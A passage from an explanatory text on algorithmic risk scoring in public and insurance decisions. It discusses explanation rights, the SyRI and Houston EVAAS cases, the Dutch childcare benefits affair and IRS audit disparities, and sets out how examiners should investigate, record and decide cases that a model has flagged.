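This seems narrower than a ban on machine learning, though it is sometimes read as one. A model that developers train once, test and then leave unchanged does not revise its rules while in use, and an authority could approve each new version. The harder requirement is to explain the result in detail. A welfare office that knew only three SHAP values for an applicant, and had never tested whether they were faithful to the model, could hardly claim to meet it. French law also requires authorities to state the legal and factual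 grounds for most unfavourable individual decisions, and a model's score of 0.87 is neither a legal ground nor a fact about the applicant's situation.

The Dutch SyRI case concerned flags rather than final decisions. SyRI (System Risk Indication) combined data from several public bodies, including work, tax, benefit, housing and debt records, to pick out people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. It then produced a risk report, which could lead to an investigation. The government kept the risk indicators and the model secret because it feared people would adapt their behaviour to them. The law did not require anyone to tell people they were the subject of a report.

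In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found the system too opaque and too hard to check for the intrusion to be proportionate. The government said SyRI did not use self-learning methods, but the court could not verify this because it had not seen the model. The court was also concerned that the authorities had used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods, where a hidden bias could do particular harm. The government did not appeal.

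The court considered that a risk report could significantly affect a person's private life even though an official still had to investigate. It did not decide whether producing one was an automated decision under the GDPR. The judgment was based on the combination of large-scale data linking, secrecy and weak safeguards, so it doesn't establish that everyone flagged for possible fraud must be sent a letter. But it undermines the common argument that nobody is owed an explanation until there is a final decision.

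The Houston Independent School District rated teachers with EVAAS, a statistical system that estimates how much each teacher adds to pupils' test results. Teachers could lose their jobs over these ratings, and in 2012 the district set a goal of removing 85 percent of those whose ratings it considered ineffective. SAS, the company that ran the system, treated the formulas and software as trade secrets, so neither the teachers nor the district could recalculate a score.

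The teachers' union sued, and in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge allowed a trial on its claim that the district had violated procedural due process. Due process is the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure before the state takes away a person's liberty or property, which can include a public employee's job. The union's expert had some access to the system but could not reproduce the scores. Mistakes in the data or the code could make scores wrong, and the district was reluctant to rerun the analysis because correcting one teacher's score could change those of others. The judge reasoned that a teacher who could not check the calculation could not meaningfully contest a dismissal based on it.

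The judge did not order SAS to reveal its secrets. If a secret algorithm can't be reconciled with due process, he wrote, the remedy is to overturn the policy of using it for such decisions. This puts the burden on the public body, which can choose a system that people can check. The other claims failed, including one that it was irrational to use the scores at all. The remaining claim was about whether teachers could verify their scores, not whether the scores measured good teaching. The parties settled later that year, before a trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such scores while they remained unverifiable.

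### What a rule and a score can supply

Suppose a self-employed carer bills for 19 hours and an organisation refuses the bill without a human check, either under the 16-hour rule or because the model scored it 0.87. No single country's law contains all the standards below, and some would not cover an insurance claim. The comparison shows what information each kind of system could supply if they all applied.

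| Standard | The rule with its rationale | The black-box score |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | The limit of 16, the figure of 19 and how the rule compares them | The data used, the main factors and perhaps a counterfactual, if they are faithful |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Probably nothing, because a simple rule is not an AI system | The role of the score and the main elements of the decision |
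| US credit law | "Length of working day" | Up to about four principal reasons, if the organisation can identify them accurately |
| French Constitutional Council | The condition and how it applied to this bill | A detailed account of how the model treated this bill, which post-hoc methods may not provide |
| SyRI judgment | The risk indicator, which a court can assess | Enough about the model and its indicators for a court to assess them |
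| Houston judgment | A sum that the carer can check on paper | Access to the data and method, or another way of checking the score independently |

The organisation can meet most of these standards for the rule in two sentences. For the model, it can meet them only after extra work, and it can't be sure of the result. Under US credit law the extra work is modest because lenders already produce reason codes, though possibly nobody has tested whether those codes are faithful to the model. Under the Houston judgment, a post-hoc explanation would not help, because a list of SHAP values doesn't let the carer check whether the software calculated 0.87 correctly, just as "equal weighting" didn't let CK check her score.

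The rule has the advantage in this comparison mostly because its condition is visible. None of these standards clearly requires the organisation to disclose the rationale, and US credit law expressly lets lenders leave out how or why a factor counted. Robodebt's averaging would have been easy to explain accurately ("we divided your yearly income by 26"), but the debts would still have been unlawful.

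A good letter would therefore include more than these standards require. For the rule, it might read: "You billed for 19 hours on one day. We refuse bills for more than 16 hours by one carer, because a carer needs time to sleep, eat and travel. If a colleague worked some of these hours, or if you provide live-in care, please send us the rota or the contract." The carer then knows why the organisation thinks the bill is wrong and which document would prove otherwise.

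An accurate letter about the score might read: "Our model rated your bill at 0.87, and we refuse bills above 0.80. It used the length of the day, the date you registered and the distance between your clients. A bill for 15 hours would have scored 0.78." The carer can correct a mistyped figure or a wrong registration date. If the figures are right, the rota may show that the work was genuine, but the organisation doesn't ask for it in the letter because the model has no input for a rota. The carer can also object that counting a recent registration against someone is unfair, but can't answer the organisation's reason for counting it, because the organisation hasn't given one.

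## What can an auditor do with a case that only a score has flagged?

Some reviewers know too little about a flag to explain it. From April 2013 to November 2019, a model selected childcare and rent benefit applications for Dutch officials to check. The officials saw neither the score nor the reason an application was selected.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch finance ministry described how the selection worked in a letter to parliament (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). The benefits agency trained the model on thousands of applications that staff had found correct or incorrect. Each month, before the agency paid out, the model gave every new or changed application a score between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90 percent of applications scored below 0.2. Staff checked as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for. For childcare benefit,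 the inputs included income, debts to the agency, the number of children and the distance between home and childcare. Until October 2018 they also included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

Reviewers compared each application with the legal requirements and asked for documents if something seemed wrong. Meanwhile, the agency withheld payment on new applications, sometimes for several months, and withheld any increase an existing recipient had requested. If a parent didn't send the documents, or the agency failed to record them properly, the parent could wrongly lose benefit. In a second letter, the Ministerie van Financiën (2022) acknowledged that the agency had applied the law strictly until the end of 2019. A reviewer could stop childcare benefit and demand it back because some information was missing or the parent had not paid a small part of their own contribution.

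Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes parents who had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Some went into debt or lost their homes, and some couples divorced. If the agency had labelled a parent a fraudster and wanted more than 3,000 euros back, it assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and refused to let the parent pay in instalments. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer, partly because the officials did not know either, according to EDRi's *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines*.

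In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded that the agency had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law (Associated Press), and the government fell the next month. A second inquiry found in 2024 that all three branches of government had been blind to their unjust treatment of citizens, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' summary, *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*. The data protection authority judged the use of nationality in the model discriminatory. Its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021) fined the finance minister 2.75 million euros in total for unlawful processing, which included keeping records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities.

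The model was only one part of the affair. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study by the benefits agency Dienst Toeslagen, reports that the model selected nearly 93,000 applications from just over 80,000 people. Reviewers reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 percent of cases. The government later recognised about 5,500 of these people as victims of the affair. It had already compensated 19,000 parents by mid-2021, so most victims came to the agency's attention in other ways.

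The agency also compared how reviewers handled cases from the model and cases from other checks. For childcare benefit, the other cases came from a check on people who received large amounts.

| Childcare benefit | Selected by the model | Selected for a large benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Applications in the sample | 600 | 600 |
| Agency asked for information | 448 | 499 |
| No reply, or an incomplete one | 221 | 197 |
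| Agency sent a reminder | 71 | 14 |
| Parent objected or asked for a revision | 67 | 81 |
| Parent succeeded | 46 | 51 |

The study found no sign that reviewers treated the model's cases more harshly. This is limited reassurance, because both groups fared badly and the study did not examine whether individual decisions were right. It separately examined 100 childcare applications that the model had selected and reviewers had stopped. The agency had asked 92 of these parents for information, and 88 had sent no reply or an incomplete one. The agency sent reminders to only six of the 88, although the law required a reminder before it could stop a benefit. In most of these cases, the reviewer had an unanswered or incompletely answered letter, which is weak evidence that a parent had no right to the money.

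### The score selects and the evidence decides

The usual defence of an unexplained score is that it only selects the case, and a person then gathers the evidence for the decision. Whether this defence holds depends on what the reviewer does between the flag and the decision. It is good in principle, since an anonymous tip can also be a reason to open a file, even if nobody ever learns who sent it, provided the investigator then finds out what happened. But the Dutch agency could have offered the same defence, because its staff, rather than its model, made every decision.

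Suppose an examiner receives the home-care claim for 19 hours, and the contract pays only for visits that took place but allows pooled billing.

1. The examiner turns the flag into a question that evidence can answer: did the provider's staff work these 19 hours?
2. She asks the provider for the rota and the signed timesheets. She explains that the bill shows 19 hours under one name and asks whether several carers shared the work.
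3. The rota lists two carers, one for 11 hours and one for 8. This accounts for the long day.
4. She compares the visits with the insurer's other records. The provider billed a visit to one client's home from 2 p.m. to 6 p.m., but a hospital bill shows that the client had been in hospital since that morning.
5. She asks the provider about this visit. The provider replies that its office billed from the planned rota and had not heard about the hospital.
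6. She pays 15 hours and refuses four.

Her written finding might read: "We will pay 15 of the 19 hours. Two carers shared the work, which your contract allows. We will not pay for the visit from 2 p.m. to 6 p.m., because the client was in hospital and the contract covers only visits that took place. If you have evidence that this visit took place, please send it to us."

The finding doesn't mention the score, and it would be just as good if the examiner had drawn the claim at random. It also doesn't accuse anyone of fraud, because the evidence fits a clerical error. (The insurer may still have a legal duty to disclose that software selected the claim.)

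This finding is sound because the hospital bill is independent of the score. If the examiner had written that 19 hours is a suspiciously long day and that the provider is new, she would only have repeated two of the model's inputs, which can't confirm the 0.87 because it already reflects them. A simple check is to cross out the score and its inputs and see whether the remaining grounds support the decision. The bill for 19 hours can stay in the file as the thing under investigation, but not as proof that the bill is false.

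The provider also needs a real chance to clear itself. It could explain the long day because the examiner told it what looked odd, whereas Dutch parents often couldn't find out which document was missing. The examiner must be free to close the case. If the score is well calibrated, about 13 in every 100 claims that score 0.87 are honest, so an examiner who has handled several hundred of them and never cleared one probably isn't looking for innocent explanations.

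All this takes time, so the Dutch agency sensibly limited the number of cases to what its staff could handle. If an insurer's model flags 40 claims a day and the examiner can properly review only 12, the insurer should raise the threshold or hire more examiners, because the other 28 would otherwise be decided, in effect, by score.

### When selection itself is unequal

Even when a careful investigation ends in payment, the provider has to find documents and wait for its money. The strain can be much worse for people who live on benefits. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that a person in Denmark who spoke to Amnesty International compared an investigation for benefit fraud to having a gun pointed at them.

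If a model selects one group far more often than another, that group bears more of the burden of being examined, even if the decisions afterwards are fair. The most detailed evidence comes from American income tax, where an "audit" is an examination of someone's tax return. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) covers about 148 million returns for 2014. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, had audited about 780,000 of them.

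The IRS does not record race, so the researchers used first names, surnames and neighbourhoods to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black. They then calculated the difference in audit rates in two ways. In the first, every taxpayer counts partly towards both groups:

difference = Σ bᵢYᵢ / Σ bᵢ − Σ (1 − bᵢ)Yᵢ / Σ (1 − bᵢ)

Here bᵢ is the probability that taxpayer i is Black, and Yᵢ is 1 if the IRS audited the return and 0 if it didn't. The second method fits a straight line to the audit rates at different probabilities and compares the line's values at probabilities 0 and 1.

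An invented example shows how the methods differ. Suppose 1,000 taxpayers each have an 80 percent probability of being Black, and the IRS audits 12 of them. Another 1,000 each have a 10 percent probability, and the IRS audits five. The first method assigns 10.1 audits to 900 Black taxpayers and 6.9 audits to 1,100 others, which gives audit rates of 1.12 and 0.63 percent, a difference of about 0.5 percentage points. The straight line runs from an audit rate of 0.4 percent at zero probability of being Black to 1.4 percent at 100 percent probability, a difference of 1.0 percentage point.

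The first estimate is too low if Black taxpayers are audited more often than other people with the same estimated probability of being Black, because the method attributes some of their audits to the other group. The second is too high if, even within the same race, people with higher estimated probabilities are audited more often, for example because names and neighbourhoods are also related to income. Elzayn and colleagues matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include race, and found that both conditions held. The true difference should therefore lie between the two estimates.

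Across all taxpayers, the estimated audit rate was 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points higher for Black taxpayers than for others. The lower estimate corresponds to an audit rate of 1.24 percent for Black taxpayers and 0.43 percent for others. The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others.

Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to workers with low and middle incomes that is larger for those with children. Among these claimants, the audit rate for Black taxpayers was 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate for others. An automated system called the Dependent Database, which did not use race as an input, had selected about three-quarters of the audited EITC returns. Black claimants also faced more audits than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts, so larger errors did not explain the gap.

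To investigate the cause, the researchers used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected returns to simulate different ways of choosing whom to audit. A model that looked for overclaimed credits picked Black claimants more often than others. A model that looked for the largest total of unpaid tax picked them less often. The largest amounts came from people who hid business income, and these people were disproportionately not Black. Black claimants' returns more often appeared to break the rules on who may claim a child. The IRS had chosen to look mainly for overclaimed credits, so much of the disparity came from the choice of what to predict. (The researchers couldn't publish the details of the real selection system, so their simulations don't show exactly how it produced the gap.)

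This disparity would have remained even if examiners had handled every selected return perfectly. The IRS conducted 94 percent of its EITC audits by mail, and about two-thirds took place before it paid the refund. A taxpayer who did not answer an audit letter usually lost the credit.

An insurer faces the same choice when it trains a model. A model trained to predict paperwork errors may keep selecting small providers without office staff, while one trained to predict money lost might select large providers. Amsterdam's Smart Check had already shown that unequal flagging is hard to correct later by reweighting the cases.

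In a letter to the Senate, the IRS (2023) accepted the general findings, which its own research had confirmed. It promised to conduct fewer mail audits focused on the EITC and some other credits. It had also changed how its risk scoring used information about where children live and planned to test two alternative selection methods. In *Prepared Remarks*, Werfel (2023), the head of the agency, promised that the IRS would never use estimates of race to select individual taxpayers.

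The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, saw no evidence that the IRS had comprehensively reviewed the rules and filters in the Dependent Database, according to FedScoop's *IRS’s AI system to flag returns for audit may include unintended bias*. Financial Planning's *IRS tax audits may show unintended racial, ethnic bias* reports that the GAO also faulted the IRS for using past audit results to plan new audits, even if a case had ended only because the taxpayer never replied. The IRS could therefore keep selecting people who don't answer letters instead of people whose returns are wrong. IRS research had found that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply.

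The Dutch model may have had this weakness too, because developers retrained it on cases it had selected. If a reviewer stopped a benefit because a document had gone missing, the model could learn the case as an example of an incorrect application.

The US Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA) reviewed the changes in a 2025 report, *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024*. The IRS had cut EITC audits and was testing two new selection models. But TIGTA found that the agency had no results yet and still had to define its process for reducing the disparity.

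### How a flag affects the reading of a file

If the examiner sees the 0.87 score before she reads the provider's reply about the hospital visit, an office that bills from its planned rota may seem to her to be making a convenient excuse. In the trials of AI advice, people often accepted wrong recommendations. An examiner may likewise give a high score too much weight when the evidence is ambiguous.

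In the Dutch files, the model's selection may have made reviewers more suspicious. Reviewers could mark a person so that staff would check every later application or change by hand, which meant one selection could lead to more checks. They did this for 233 of the 600 childcare applications the model selected and for 186 of the 600 in the comparison group. Among the applications they had stopped, the figures were 91 and 51 out of 100. The agency's instructions left the choice to the reviewer, so suspicion could have influenced it, but the cases may also have differed.

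The Ministerie van Financiën reported in 2022 that the agency had also added the score to the assessments of a team that looked into signs of abuse, and that this team could pass it on to fraud investigators. A score meant to set the order of work could then look like evidence against the person.

Hiding the score from the reviewer may help, but it isn't enough. Dutch reviewers never saw the score, but they still knew the case had been selected. They didn't know why, so they had no specific fact to check or ask the parent about. It seems better to tell the reviewer the reason, such as 19 hours under one name, and withhold the score until she has written down a provisional finding.

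The insurer could also mix some randomly chosen claims in with the flagged ones without telling examiners which are which. Examiners could then no longer assume that a claim was suspicious because they had been asked to review it. If they found fraud almost as often in the random claims as in the flagged ones, the insurer would know that the model was adding little or that its examiners were finding fraud wherever they looked.

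### What agencies now record

The Dutch benefits agency has replaced its unexplained scores for rent benefit with stated reasons. Palmen-Schlangen (2025), in *Ingebruikname van het selectiemodel IGB-Huur*, informed parliament as the responsible state secretary that a new selection model would start on 1 June 2025. It uses two criteria:

- The applicant owns the rented home. Owners have no right to rent benefit for their own home.
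- Someone with a relationship to the applicant is registered at the same address but is missing from the application. The two may count as partners, which would affect the benefit.

Each of these rules has a rationale that suggests what to check. When the Ministerie van Financiën first described the plan in 2021, it said the reviewer would know why the model had selected an application and would tell the applicant. Before the launch, the agency assessed the effects on human rights and privacy, tested for statistical bias and checked the criteria against random samples. Palmen-Schlangen maintains that the criteria prevent unfair selection of particular groups. The second criterion will presumably select blended families more often than others, so the agency should keep testing for this. Dienst Toeslagen says its policy on algorithms makes random samples the foundation of its checks.

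Tax and customs authorities in the Netherlands now also describe their algorithms in a public register. The Ministerie van Financiën (2025) counted 35 entries from the tax service, 48 from customs and five from the benefits agency. The benefits agency was due to finish registering its algorithms in 2026, according to another letter from the Ministerie van Financiën, and its plan for 2026 to 2028 adds its own safeguards (Dienst Toeslagen). A register entry describes what a system is for and how it works in general, but not why customs opened a particular container, so customs has to record that reason in the case file.

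### What belongs in the case file

For the home-care claim, the file might contain the following:

| Part of the file | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs | 19 hours; provider registered seven months ago; clients 45 km apart. The source of each figure and the date the software read it. |
| Rule or model version | Fraud model, version 4, trained in January 2026. Score 0.87, threshold 0.80. |
| Explanation shown | "Unusual hours" and "recent registration", exactly as they appeared on the screen, with the method that produced them. |
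| Checks made | Request for rota and timesheets, 4 May; reply, 11 May. Comparison with hospital bills, 12 May. Question about the afternoon visit, 12 May; reply, 14 May. |
| Grounds of decision | Two carers shared the work, as the contract allows. The client was in hospital during one visit, and the contract pays only for visits that took place. Pay 15 hours, refuse four. |

The first three entries let someone reconstruct the flag later. The Dutch agency changed its model over the years, and its 2024 study did not assess whether the model had selected each applicant correctly, because nobody could reconstruct the selections. The exact explanation belongs in the file because it may be impossible to reproduce after the model is retrained.

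The record of checks should include evidence in the provider's favour and the date each document arrived. If the insurer loses a timesheet, the file will at least show that the provider sent one. The record should also distinguish a missing reply from a reply showing that the visit did not take place, so that developers don't later train the model to treat a missing reply as fraud.

The examiner should record the grounds in a separate entry so that a supervisor can read them without the score. If the supervisor needs the 0.87 score to make sense of them, the examiner still has work to do on the case.

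### When the auditor should decline to act

An examiner should not refuse a claim or accuse a provider on the score alone. The score gives the probability of fraud before review, and a review that finds nothing lowers that probability. Among claims scored 0.87, 87 of every 100 are fraudulent, so refusing them all would be right most of the time. Suppose, though, that a full review exposes nine in ten fraudulent claims and never finds fraud in an honest one. It would find fraud in about 78 of the 100 claims and nothing wrong with the other 22, which consist of 13 honest claims and about nine missed frauds. The probability of fraud in those 22 is about 40 percent, although the screen still shows 0.87.

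The examiner should also decline to rely on an explanation that nobody can check against the file, such as "autoencoder reconstruction error". If the explanation cites a distance of 45 km between clients but their addresses are 4 km apart, she should have the error corrected and the claim scored again. She may still refuse the claim if other evidence, such as the hospital bill, justifies the refusal on its own.

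A provider that doesn't reply is harder to deal with. If the contract requires providers to prove their hours and this one ignores both the request and a reminder, the insurer may be entitled to refuse the unproven hours. The letter should then give missing proof as the reason and not suggest fraud, since MiDAS wrongly treated missed deadlines as fraud. The insurer should also ask some unflagged providers for the same proof. Otherwise only flagged providers have to prove their hours, and a provider that has lost its timesheets is paid unless the model flags it.
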